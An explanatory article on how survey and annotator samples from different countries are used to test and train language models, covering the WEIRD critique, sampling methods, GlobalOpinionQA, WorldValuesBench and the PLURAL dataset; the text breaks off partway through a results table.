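# Global and cross-cultural sampling in AI value and preference data

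## Why it matters who is asked

Global and cross-cultural sampling means recruiting people in many countries to supply the opinions, values and preferences that developers use to test or train AI systems. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to continue whatever a user types. The first human preference data for these models came from small groups of workers, mostly American or English-speaking. Later projects recruited more widely. PRISM gathered ratings from people born in 75 countries, and Community Alignment drew matched samples in five countries.

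### How human answers enter a model

One way researchers use human answers is to test a model. They give it a question from an opinion survey, with the same answer options, and compare its response with the answers of people in each country. *WEIRD*, an encyclopedia entry (Henrich, 2024), describes a 2023 comparison in which Atari and colleagues set ChatGPT's responses to survey questions and psychological tasks beside those of representative samples from around the world. ChatGPT's responses were closest to those of people in the United States, New Zealand and Germany, and far from those of people in Africa and the Middle East. If the survey missed a group, such a test cannot show how far the model is from that group.

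The other use is training. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. First, annotators, the people who rate or compare outputs, rank several responses to the same prompt. Second, if more than one annotator ranked the same responses, the designers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. Third, they use the results to build a reward model, a separate model that can score any response. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Both approaches rely on a preference dataset, a record of which responses people preferred.

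Anthropic's researchers described an early version of this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their reward model turned the gap between two scores into a predicted chance that a person would prefer response A to response B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. A gap of zero means an even split, and a gap of one means that about 73% prefer A. These percentages describe people like those who made the comparisons. The researchers noted that the scores predict what users will like if the crowdworkers represent those users well.

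Whether a narrow pool of annotators is a fault depends on their role, and Coyne separates three roles that developers often confuse. In the first, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. The designers may overrule them freely and should pick whoever imitates them best, so a representative pool has no special value. In the second, annotators supply evidence, either about facts, where expertise counts, or about what a community believes, as in a poll. In the third, annotators have some authority over how the system behaves. Coyne argues that they can have this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public, and probably only if the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. The case for global sampling therefore rests on treating annotators as evidence about communities or as representatives. In practice, annotators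 often have little power. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that annotators' judgments become the "human preferences" a model learns, but managers and clients often decide which values count.

### The WEIRD critique and its AI counterpart

Concern about narrow samples predates language models. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) popularized the label WEIRD for the Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies that supply most participants in behavioural research. They cited an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 68% of participants came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, which have 12% of the world's population. Even within the United States the samples were narrow, and 67% of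 the American samples in the main social psychology journal consisted solely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

A narrow sample does little harm if people everywhere respond alike, or if the sample is near the middle of the human range. Henrich and colleagues checked both possibilities against studies that compared populations on topics from visual illusions to fairness and moral reasoning. Responses varied a good deal, and WEIRD participants were often at the extreme. They left out personal values because researchers already expect those to differ between societies. If anything, this strengthens the case for sampling broadly when collecting AI preference data. Much of that data concerns values, and nobody had grounds to think that one country's values could represent the rest.

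Henrich reported in 2024 that over 90% of participants in experiments still came from the United States, Canada and a few Western European countries. He also warns against dividing the world into WEIRD and non-WEIRD people, which he likens to sorting animals into penguins and non-penguins. Ghai makes the same objection in *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy*. This matters for sampling because responses from a handful of participants in one non-Western country are weak evidence about people in another, or about other people in the same country.

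Anthropic's 2022 dataset, known as HH for "helpful and harmless", was similarly narrow. The researchers hired US-based workers with a "Masters" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and some freelancers from Upwork. Workers chatted with a model on topics they chose and, at each turn, picked the more helpful of two responses, or the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behaviour. When the researchers reviewed the Mechanical Turk workers, they found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

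A demographic survey of these people covered 115 "general" workers and another 28 "select" workers, who regularly received the high-priority tasks. Of the 115, 94 were white and one was Hispanic. None of the 28 was over 54. The team had tried an international pool but judged its data considerably worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. They had also guessed that people who wrote well would be better judges of responses. That may be true, but selecting for writing ability favours fluent writers of English regardless of how well they judge.

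Adding annotators does not by itself make a sample more international. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a training dataset, used about 1,000 annotators, all based in the United States.

### What a sample can and cannot guarantee

Every survey draws its participants from a sampling frame, a list or pool of people, and anyone outside the frame cannot enter the sample. In New Zealand, the World Values Survey, a long-running study of values in many countries, used the electoral roll. The roll lists citizens and permanent residents of voting age, who are legally required to enroll, so adults on temporary visas could not be selected. For HH, the frame was mainly a set of qualified American workers on one website.

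In a probability sample, every member of the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Researchers can therefore correct for unequal chances by weighting, so a person with a 1-in-1,000 chance counts for 1,000 people and a person with a 1-in-5,000 chance counts for 5,000. This lets researchers oversample a small group, recruiting more of its members than its share of the population would give, to estimate its views properly. They then weight those members down in the national total.

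A quota sample, also called a balanced sample, works differently. Researchers set targets for a few traits and accept people until the sample matches them. Nothing follows about any other trait. Take an invented country in which half the adults are women, 40% are under 40, and a religious minority makes up 10% of every age and gender group. A company recruits 1,000 people online:

| Group | Share of population | People recruited | Minority members, if proportional | Minority members recruited |
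|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 40 | 20% | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| Men under 40 | 20% | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| Women 40 and over | 30% | 300 | 30 | 3 |
| Men 40 and over | 30% | 300 | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

The sample matches the population on age and gender, but it contains ten members of the minority when it should have a hundred, perhaps because few of them live where the company advertises. Raising the targets for women or young people would not fix this. Ten people are also too few to estimate the group's views precisely. If eight of them favour some answer, the true share in the group could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%, and even that range makes the generous assumption that the ten were drawn at random from the group.

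"Nationally representative" can describe either kind of sample. It means that the sample matches the country's population on stated traits, so the phrase is of little use unless the reader knows which traits were matched and how. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-country survey run alongside Community Alignment. Its samples were matched on age, gender, education and region, but not religion, and on race only in the United States.

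### The World Values Survey

AI researchers often use the World Values Survey to study how values differ around the world. The survey began in 1981 and has covered almost 120 societies in seven waves. National teams mostly interview people face to face at home. In the fifth wave, the target population was adults who had lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language. The survey's general guidelines describe a full probability sample as preferable but possibly too expensive, and procedures differ between countries. For the seventh wave, the target was 1,200 interviews in countries with more than two million people, 1,000 in smaller ones, and at least 1,500 in very large or diverse ones such as India. These are effective sample sizes, adjusted because interviews with neighbours yield less information than the same number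 spread across a country.

Sampling only private households leaves out anyone who sleeps on the street, in a prison or in a barracks. The Russian sample design catalogued by the International Household Survey Network explicitly excluded prisons, military settlements and hospitals. In Serbia, the World Values Survey team defined its population as citizens, which is narrower than the general rule.

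Surveys can also miss whole regions. The World Values Survey's standard is to cover at least 95% of a country's population, according to its Indonesian team, WVS Indonesia. In Myanmar in 2020, it covered 11 of 15 states and regions, with 91% of the population. The excluded areas included Kachin, Kayah and Chin, three states named after ethnic minority peoples, though the survey did reach Shan, Kayin and Mon, which are also named after minority peoples. Even if nothing goes wrong, a group that makes up 2% of a country's population will supply only about 24 of 1,200 interviews. Still, door-to-door interviewers can reach people without an internet connection, which an online panel cannot.

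The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found two main axes of difference in the survey's answers. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion and established belief, to secular-rational values, which emphasize reason and social change. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. If a user asked a chatbot whether to leave a safe job for one they would love, a reply near the survival end would focus on the lost salary, while one near the self-expression end would focus on the chance of a more fulfilling life. Zhang and colleagues, who use the axes to compare people with models, acknowledge that the axes do not cover all variation in human values. A country's average position on the axes also does not show how much its people differ.

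### Five choices that decide who is heard

Anyone who collects such data, whether for a survey or for training, has to settle five things.

1. Which countries to include. A person in an excluded country has no influence, however good the sampling elsewhere.
2. Which frame to use within each country. An electoral roll, a set of households and a pool of online workers contain different people, and the online pool is likely to favour those with more schooling and better connections.
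3. Which language and device participants need. Rating a chatbot usually takes a screen, an internet connection and enough confidence to read long answers in whatever language the project offers. A home interview asks for less, though someone still has to translate the questions.
4. Which traits to match. Age and gender are easy to ask about. Religion, caste, disability or sexuality may be sensitive, or may lack a reliable national figure to match against.
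5. How to aggregate the answers, that is, how to turn many people's judgments into one score, ranking or training signal.

The last choice can cancel the gains from the other four. If 80% of the minority in the invented country, but only 30% of everyone else, prefer response A to response B, then A wins 30.5% of the votes in the flawed sample, which has ten minority members, and 35% in the sample with the full hundred. Under the reward formula above, B's lead over A shrinks from about 0.82 to about 0.62. The better sample is more accurate, but B still scores higher, so training still pushes the model towards B for every user, including the minority.

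Quality control can have a similar effect before votes are counted. *HelpSteer2* collected up to five annotations for each sample, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped annotators who consistently disagreed with others. This removes careless work, but also considered answers that few others share. Coyne considers agreement between annotators a sensible check when they are finding a fact or imitating a designer, but inappropriate when they are representing a divided public. He adds that where a majority and a minority have very different preferences, annotations may need to be weighted by group in the evidence and authority roles.

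### Marginalized groups and national samples

A marginalized group is one whose members have less power or standing in their society because of a shared trait or status. It need not be small. Under apartheid, Black South Africans were a large majority of the population but had almost no political power, while the white minority ruled. A proportional sample will include many members of a marginalized majority if its sampling frame covers them, but a small marginalized group may need to be oversampled before researchers can estimate its views.

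Whether people count as marginalized also depends on whether they are compared with the rest of the world or with the rest of their country. Most people in a poor country with little presence in AI data may belong to its national majority and still be marginal on a world scale, so adding them is a real change. But the same national sample may contain very few members of that country's own persecuted or excluded groups, and the majority may outvote those few when responses are aggregated. It is therefore unclear whether recruiting in more countries brings marginalized groups into the data or mainly adds the views of more national majorities.

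## GlobalOpinionQA: comparing model answers with national surveys

Researchers can compare a model's answers with those of people in many countries by reusing existing surveys. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, introduced an early and much-reused test of this kind. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions and the share of respondents in each country who chose each answer. Of these questions, 353 come from the World Values Survey and 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. One question asks whether men make better business executives than women, and another asks whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce.

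Both surveys aim for nationally representative probability samples, so their answers represent national opinion much better than those from a pool of online workers would. GlobalOpinionQA tests models, while a later project, PLURAL, turns survey answers into training data.

### How the score works

Durmus and colleagues gave a model each question with its answer options, then added wording that committed the model to naming one of them. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option. This gave them a full distribution, such as 70% "agree" and 30% "disagree", to set beside the distribution of answers in a country. The score for model $m$ and country $c$ is the average similarity over $n$ questions:

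$$S_{mc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n} \text{Sim}\big(P_m(q),\,P_c(q)\big)$$

Here $P_m(q)$ is the model's distribution on question $q$ and $P_c(q)$ is the country's. Every question counts equally, so the result mostly reflects Pew's questions, which make up 86% of the total.

Similarity is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is easy to confuse with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The divergence measures how far two distributions $P$ and $Q$ lie from their midpoint $M$:

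$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

By the usual definition, the distance is the square root of the divergence. Durmus and colleagues write "distance" without spelling out the root or the base of the logarithm, so the natural reading is

$$\text{Sim}(P,Q) = 1 - \sqrt{\text{JSD}(P,Q)}$$

With base-2 logarithms, this score runs from 0, when the two distributions share no option, to 1, when they are identical. Taking the square root makes small differences look larger, so a divergence of 0.01 becomes a distance of 0.1. Anyone comparing scores across studies has to check whether each study used the divergence or the distance.

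### Three ways of asking

The team tested one Anthropic chat model. Its training text was mostly English, and most of its human feedback came from North Americans. The team asked it the questions in three ways.

With the default prompt, which used the survey questions as written, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. But they were much more one-sided than the responses from any country. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model assigned a probability of 1.35% to the strong economy, which 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose.

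When the team compared versions of the model with different amounts of RLHF, they were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. This is only weak evidence that the North American annotators didn't cause the tilt, because the comparison varied the amount of feedback and not who gave it.

The second prompt asked how someone from a named country would answer. Across the six countries tested, the answers generally moved towards those of the country named, but on some questions they moved too far. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, while the largest group, 42.1%, called it acceptable. By default the model put 0.8% on "unacceptable". When asked to answer as a Russian, it gave a stereotyped response, putting 73.9% on "unacceptable" and 0.5% on "acceptable", and citing traditional family values and Orthodox Christian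 morality.

For the third prompt, the team used the model to translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers checked the translations. The model's answers still did not most closely match those of people who speak these languages. Its answers in Russian, for example, were closer to American, Canadian and some European opinion than to Russian opinion. The second and third prompts gave opposite results on one question, which asked whether the government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests. In the survey, 57% of Turkish respondents said yes, and the model gave the same answer when asked in English how a Turk would respond. It chose free speech when asked in Turkish.

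### A perfect score that misses a minority

Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that combining everyone in a country hides a lot of disagreement. An invented example makes the problem concrete. In a country that is 90% majority and 10% minority, the majority splits 65/35 in favour on a yes/no question, and the minority splits 15/85 against. The national share in favour is $0.9 \times 65 + 0.1 \times 15 = 60\%$. Here is how three models would score on this question:

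| Model's answers (yes/no) | Similarity to whole country (60/40) | Similarity to majority (65/35) | Similarity to minority (15/85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| 65/35 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 50/50 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

The 60/40 model has a perfect national score, but its divergence from the minority is 0.164. Similarity is one minus the square root of the divergence (0.405), which gives 0.59. Without the square root, it would be 0.84. A developer choosing by national score would take the 60/40 model first and the 65/35 model second, and would reject the 50/50 model, even though it is the closest of the three to the minority.

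The 60/40 model describes the country accurately as a whole, but its score doesn't show how close it is to each group in the country. A separate score for the minority would help, though it requires enough minority respondents and a record of who they are. Oversampling the minority without a separate score would not fix the problem, because weighting would bring the national total back to 60/40.

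### Similarity and distance from the United States

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) looked for a pattern among the countries that a model resembles. The researchers put World Values Survey questions to a GPT model, which *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a review of such tests, identifies as GPT-3.5. They drew 1,000 answers to each question, roughly the size of a national sample. After cleaning the data, they compared the model's answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations on 262 variables. Henrich later summarised this comparison in his encyclopedia entry.

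For each nation, they correlated people's average answers with the model's answers across all the variables to get a similarity score. They then compared these scores with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 of the nations. The correlation was −0.70, meaning that the model's answers tended to resemble people's answers less in nations culturally further from the United States. Cultural distance statistically accounts for about half of the variation in similarity between nations (r² = 0.49).

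Similarity was at least as strongly correlated with wealth. Its correlation was 0.85 with income per person (on a logarithmic scale), 0.85 with the United Nations' Human Development Index and 0.69 with internet use. These measures tend to rise together, so the correlations cannot show which of them matters. Atari and colleagues think the most likely cause is that people in WEIRD societies wrote most of the training text. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

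The model's answers were closest to those from the United States, but Uruguay's were also among the most similar. Being closest to the United States does not mean that the model answered like an American, because when the researchers reduced the survey data to its main dimensions, the model was an outlier from all the human populations on two of the first twenty.

They also tested the model's thinking style by asking which two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, belong together. People in WEIRD societies more often pair by category (hair and beard), while people elsewhere more often pair by relationship (hair and shampoo). The model's choices were closest to those of Dutch, Finnish, Swedish and Irish participants. This is weaker evidence than the survey result because 30 of the 31 human groups did the task on a website, yourmorals.org, and were not national probability samples.

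### WorldValuesBench and the individual respondent

Both of these studies treat the country as the unit of analysis. *WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the answers of individual respondents to the World Values Survey. A model receives some facts about a respondent, such as country, education and whether they live in a town or the countryside, and has to predict the rating that person gave. The dataset combines 239 questions about values with 42 about respondents and their circumstances, yielding more than 20 million examples.

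Zhao and colleagues also changed the metric. Jensen–Shannon measures treat answers as unrelated categories, although most survey answers have an order. If everyone in a group picks 1 on a ten-point scale, a model that always picks 2 gets the same Jensen–Shannon similarity, zero, as a model that always picks 10. They used the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. They rescaled every question to run from 0 to 1 and computed

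$$W_1(U,V) = \int_0^1 |U(x)-V(x)|\,dx$$

where $U$ and $V$ give the share of people's and the model's answers at or below $x$. The model that always picks 2 is now 0.11 away from the group, and the one that always picks 10 is a full 1.0 away.

The trial used 36 questions and grouped people by continent (six), urban or rural location, and level of education (four), which made 48 groups. For each question, it sampled five people from each of the 46 groups that were large enough. The table gives the share of questions on which each model came close to the human distribution.

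| Model | Distance below 0.2 | Distance below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 11.1% | 0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.0% | 33.3% |

Alpaca and Vicuna, two small open models, did worse than a baseline that spread its answers evenly over the options. Providing facts about the respondents improved the predictions of the two larger models and worsened those of the two smaller ones. At the stricter threshold, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched people in towns better than people in the countryside, so the gap in the invented example also appears in real data. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a good fit to everyone does not imply a good fit to any particular group.

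Town and countryside are very large groups, though. Five people are too few to judge one of the 46 groups alone, so the team pooled people across groups, which gave 120 town-dwellers per question. None of the three traits identifies a religious or ethnic minority. The full dataset includes religion, so researchers could build a test for these minorities wherever the survey had interviewed enough members of the group. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) instead reuses the 36-question set to check whether invented characters give culturally plausible answers.

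### Are the answers stable enough to compare?

All these tests rely on a model's answers being fairly stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested that assumption on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with complete data for 15 countries and changed only the presentation, either by reversing the order of the answer scale or by having the model reply with a number instead of the text of an option. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

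This comparison may be slightly unfair to the models. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33 after rescaling, about three times the spread between countries. A model that gives one answer at a time has to move in steps of that size, while the average of a thousand people can change by much smaller amounts. Durmus and colleagues avoided some of this problem by recording probabilities. They also shuffled the order of the options and reported that their main conclusions remained largely the same. This can be consistent with the results of Khan and colleagues, who measured shifts in the answers, not in the ranking of countries. Format changes may alter many individual answers and still leave the ranking roughly intact once it is averaged over 2,556 questions.

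The researchers also asked the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between the countries themselves. After a program tuned the prompt on half of the questions and human answers, the ratio fell to 1.94. By this measure, even with the tuned prompt, another country's survey answers were on average closer to a nation's opinions than the answers of a model told to imitate that nation. The drop suggests that much of the original gap came from the prompt.

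Other studies of named countries seem more favourable. *Measuring the Machine* summarises work by Tao and colleagues in which naming the country improved the fit for over 70% of countries on ten World Values Survey questions. Durmus and colleagues had also found that answers moved towards those of the country named. But a model's answers can move towards Russia's, and even be closer to Russia's than to any other country's, while remaining far from what Russians say. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) describes a different failure, in which the models portrayed all countries as similar and near the middle of the scale.

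Researchers also disagree about forcing a model to choose. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others. Khan and colleagues got a similar hierarchy when they offered GPT-4o four options with no neutral one, but when they added "no preference" as a fifth, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of the 11 countries. The GlobalOpinionQA prompt also pushes the model to name an option, so when a question has no neutral option, a model that would otherwise decline to take a side still ends up with a distribution of opinions.

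Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied this kind of forced choice using the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and no neutral option. Their results therefore do not describe GlobalOpinionQA or differences between countries. Without an instruction to choose, the four GPT models they tested gave one valid answer in total. They also read a sample of 100 invalid responses from across all ten models and found that 63% argued both sides.

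They then compared multiple-choice answers with free text, such as a blog post that had to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral 7B, a small open model, did the same for 23. No proposition went from disagreement in multiple choice to agreement in free text, so the format seems to have a systematic effect in addition to any random noise.

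Asking for free text reduced the effect of wording but did not remove it. Depending on how the researchers phrased the request, GPT-3.5 took both sides on 13 propositions in free text, compared with 23 in multiple choice. Mistral did so on 10, compared with 14. In the multiple-choice version, small changes of phrasing moved each model further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. Both models still stayed in the "libertarian left" quarter of the chart throughout.

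Defenders of these tests rely on roughly that last result. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that fixed choices lose nuance, but argues that they allow consistent comparison at scale. It cites work by Rozado in which models' political leanings kept the same direction across different questionnaires. This evidence supports claims about the direction of a model's leaning better than claims about its exact position. Khan and colleagues also do not call survey-based tests fundamentally invalid, but they want researchers to register their methods in advance and deliberately try to break their own results. Röttger and colleagues recommend tests that resemble real use and claims limited to the setting tested. By that standard, researchers could reasonably claim that a model's answers to these questions in English were closest to Americans' answers, but not that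 the model has American values.

### Does speaking a language bring its speakers' values?

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, prompted each model to simulate a survey of ten random people on a topic rather than give its own opinion. The prompts were in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese and never named a country, so only the language hinted at the country. GPT-3.5 labelled each simulated response as for or against. The team then correlated the share in favour on each topic with the corresponding share in the combined World Values Survey and European Values Survey.

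They tested three sizes of Gemma, Google's family of open models, and three generations of OpenAI models up to GPT-4o. The best correlations were only about 0.4. Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills matched people's values better in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this held only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched people's values less well.

The American tilt also depended on the language. In English, all six models were closer to American values than to local ones, meaning those of the countries whose people speak the language natively. The same was true of five models in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. The earlier finding that translation leaves the tilt in place therefore does not hold for every language and model.

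The best predictor of a good match was consistency, meaning how similar a model's results were when the team repeated the same topics. Resampled human answers had a consistency of 0.66 to 0.84, and the models were below that range. Part of this link may be statistical, because random variation lowers any correlation, so a more consistent model can score higher without its values being closer to people's. Rystrøm and colleagues give the same warning about apparent improvements and add that comparing whole nations may be too simple. Language is an especially imprecise way to identify minorities within a country, since many of their members speak the majority language.

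### Tests of newer models

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores should not be treated as scores for current systems. *MSQA* (2026), which tests 21 leading models on 1,064 natively sourced questions in 11 language groups, suggests that fluency is still a poor guide to cultural knowledge. Models with strong multilingual performance often had much weaker knowledge of local culture, and they tended to be overconfident in the areas where their knowledge was poor. However, the questions are factual, so the results do not show whose opinions the models resemble.

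*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) puts 101 of the World Values Survey's opinion questions to four models (Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4), using 13 pairings of a country with a language. It compares the models' answers under different prompts to see whether naming a country brings them closer to the answers of people there. The target is again the distribution of answers in a country. India is paired only with Hindi, so the study cannot show how the models answer in Tamil or Bengali.

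## PLURAL: turning a 92-country survey into training data

GlobalOpinionQA and its successors use survey answers to test models, whereas *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses them for training. The Cornell University team released about 500,000 synthetic preferences meant to represent the values of 2,000 survey respondents in 20 countries. Each preference is a triplet of a prompt asking for advice, a response the respondent would supposedly prefer, and one they would supposedly reject. Language models wrote all the prompts and responses, based on real survey answers.

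The researchers wanted to combine the reach of surveys with text suited to training. Raw survey answers are short, and *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports that models trained only on World Values Survey answers portrayed different cultures as more alike and lost some factual knowledge. Adding written scenarios about social norms made the portrayals more distinct again.

### Whose answers the data contains

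PLURAL draws on a joint file of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, the European Values Study. The file covers 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories between 2017 and 2022, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS Joint 2017 file* (2024). Agarwal and colleagues call this file the Integrated Values Survey, but the European Values Study uses that name for a larger merged file that goes back to 1981, in *Joint EVS/WVS Dataset 2017-2022, EVS Trend File 1981-2017, and Integrated Values Surveys*.

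To limit processing costs, the team took 100 people from each of 20 countries. They had already picked India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe for their experiments because these countries span several regions. They chose the other 15 using the eight cultural groups on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on the two value axes. They repeatedly drew a country from the group with the fewest selected so far, breaking ties at random. This spreads the data across cultures rather than in proportion to population, so Iceland has as many respondents as India. Zimbabwe is the only African country, and there are no Arab countries.

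Within each country, the researchers matched the 100 people to the national population on sex, age and education. Their simulations showed that 100 people were enough to match these traits closely, but 100 is too few to measure opinion precisely. If about half of a country holds some view, a random sample of 100 has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have two people in such a sample on average, and a 13% chance of having none.

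### From a survey answer to a training example

The team sorted the survey into 59 groups of related questions and kept those about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. They dropped perceptions, such as whether elections are fair, and personal practices, such as attending religious services. Two researchers labelled the groups independently and agreed on 79.7% of them. The team kept the 35 groups that at least one researcher had labelled as about values, then added six more after a review, for a total of 41.

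One published example seems to come from a group of questions about political action. In the World Values Survey's master questionnaire, the interviewer lists signing a petition, joining a boycott, attending a peaceful demonstration and joining a strike. For each, respondents say whether they have done it, might do it or would never do it. The respondent in the example is a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education. She was one of 1,762 adults in Brazil's 2018 sample, which the World Database of Happiness' *European/World Values Survey (2021): study BR 2018* lists as a probability sample with in-person interviews. The example does not include her answer, but the generated text fits "would never do" for strikes. Her answers went through two stages:

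1. **Writing the triplet.** A language model, picked at random from GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2, received her demographic profile, the questions and her answers. Its instructions were to write a realistic first-person request for advice, a preferred response based on her answers and a rejected response contrary to them. It had to take sides and write in English. The resulting prompt came from a factory worker who feared losing their job. Colleagues were planning an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred response was to stay out of the strike, and the rejected one leaned towards joining.
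2. **Expanding the responses.** A second prompt contained only the worker's request and one of the two positions, and asked for a convincing answer that kept to that position. The preferred response grew into several paragraphs about dismissal, official complaints and stress. The rejected response became a similarly full argument for solidarity.

The models wrote five triplets for each person and question group. For 2,000 people and 41 groups, that makes 410,000 triplets, not 500,000. After some filtering, each country has between 17,400 and 18,884 training examples, which also fits the lower total.

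The strike example goes well beyond what the woman told the interviewer. The survey asked about her own conduct, and someone who would never strike might still give different advice to a worker in a dangerous factory. The preferred response also relies heavily on the strike being unofficial, but the interviewer may not have asked about unofficial strikes. The master questionnaire mentions only "joining strikes", although IHSN's *Political action* labels the same question in the Turkish data "joining unofficial strikes".

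The instruction to take sides also removes degrees of opinion. In the Turkish data, 55.9% of respondents said they would never join such a strike, 35.7% said they might and 2.9% said they had. Turkey is not one of PLURAL's 20 countries, but its data show that many people can choose the middle option, which does not clearly support either side.

Agarwal and colleagues read 50 random triplets and judged that 98% followed the direction of the respondent's answers. A few had details that did not fit the country, such as a cannabis shop in Japan. This is good evidence that the models rarely reversed an answer, but it cannot show that respondents would have chosen the "preferred" response, because respondents never saw it.

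### Does the dataset keep disagreement within countries?

The team tested the dataset itself on 500 respondents, 100 from each of the five experimental countries. To see whether the generated responses preserved differences between countries, they trained a simple classifier to guess a respondent's country. It was right 89.4% of the time from the survey answers and 78.0% from the generated responses, compared with 20% for random guessing, so the rewriting kept most of the information that identified a respondent's country.

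To test whether PLURAL preserves diversity within countries, the researchers measured how far apart each pair of respondents was in the survey and in PLURAL. The two distributions of distances were very similar, with an average mismatch of about 5% of the average distance between respondents. The researchers conclude that PLURAL does preserve this diversity.

That conclusion is too strong because the test can compare only the relative spread of views, not the absolute amount of disagreement. Survey answers and generated text have no common unit of distance, so the team divided each set of distances by its own average. If the language models had made all 500 people half as different from each other, the result would have been the same.

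The test also does not account for who holds which view. In an invented group of ten people, eight belong to a majority who would never join a strike and two to a minority who would, so 16 of the 45 possible pairs disagree. If the generated data swapped the views of the two minority members with those of two majority members, 16 pairs would still disagree and the test would report a perfect match.

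Each triplet comes from one person's answers and profile, so the dataset keeps the link between people and their views. The profiles shown with the two full examples give country, region, sex, age, education and city size, so researchers could check whether a gap in the survey between, say, women and men remains in the triplets. These profiles omit religion and ethnicity, although the World Values Survey records both.

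### Training a model for each country

To test whether a model could learn from the data, the team trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for each of the five countries. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

They then compared the models with country scores from GLOBE, a study of culture based on about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. GLOBE has nine dimensions, such as how much a society rewards performance or accepts inequality of power. Each model responded to 100 dilemmas per dimension, and GPT-5 Mini scored the responses from 1 to 7. The measure of error was the mean absolute error:

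$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{d=1}^{9}|\hat{\mu}_d-\mu_d^*|$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_d$ is the model's average score on dimension $d$ and $\mu_d^*$ is the country's score. Training on PLURAL reduced the error in all five countries, by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). The abstract presents the 27.7% as an improvement over "strong baselines", but it is the improvement over the original, unsteered model. The other baselines were:

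- **Naming the user's country in the prompt**, which reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%.
- **Giving the model the country's GLOBE scores**, which often failed to improve on the unsteered model, even though these were the scores it had to match.
- **Training on Community Alignment**, the dataset from Zhang and colleagues, which helped somewhat in India but not in Brazil, despite supplying more training examples than PLURAL in both countries.

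For India, the team also ran the same pipeline on PersonaHub, a collection of invented characters, to see whether real survey answers made a difference:

| Training data | Mean absolute error for India | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| PersonaHub, about 5,000 triplets | 1.213 | −7.0% |
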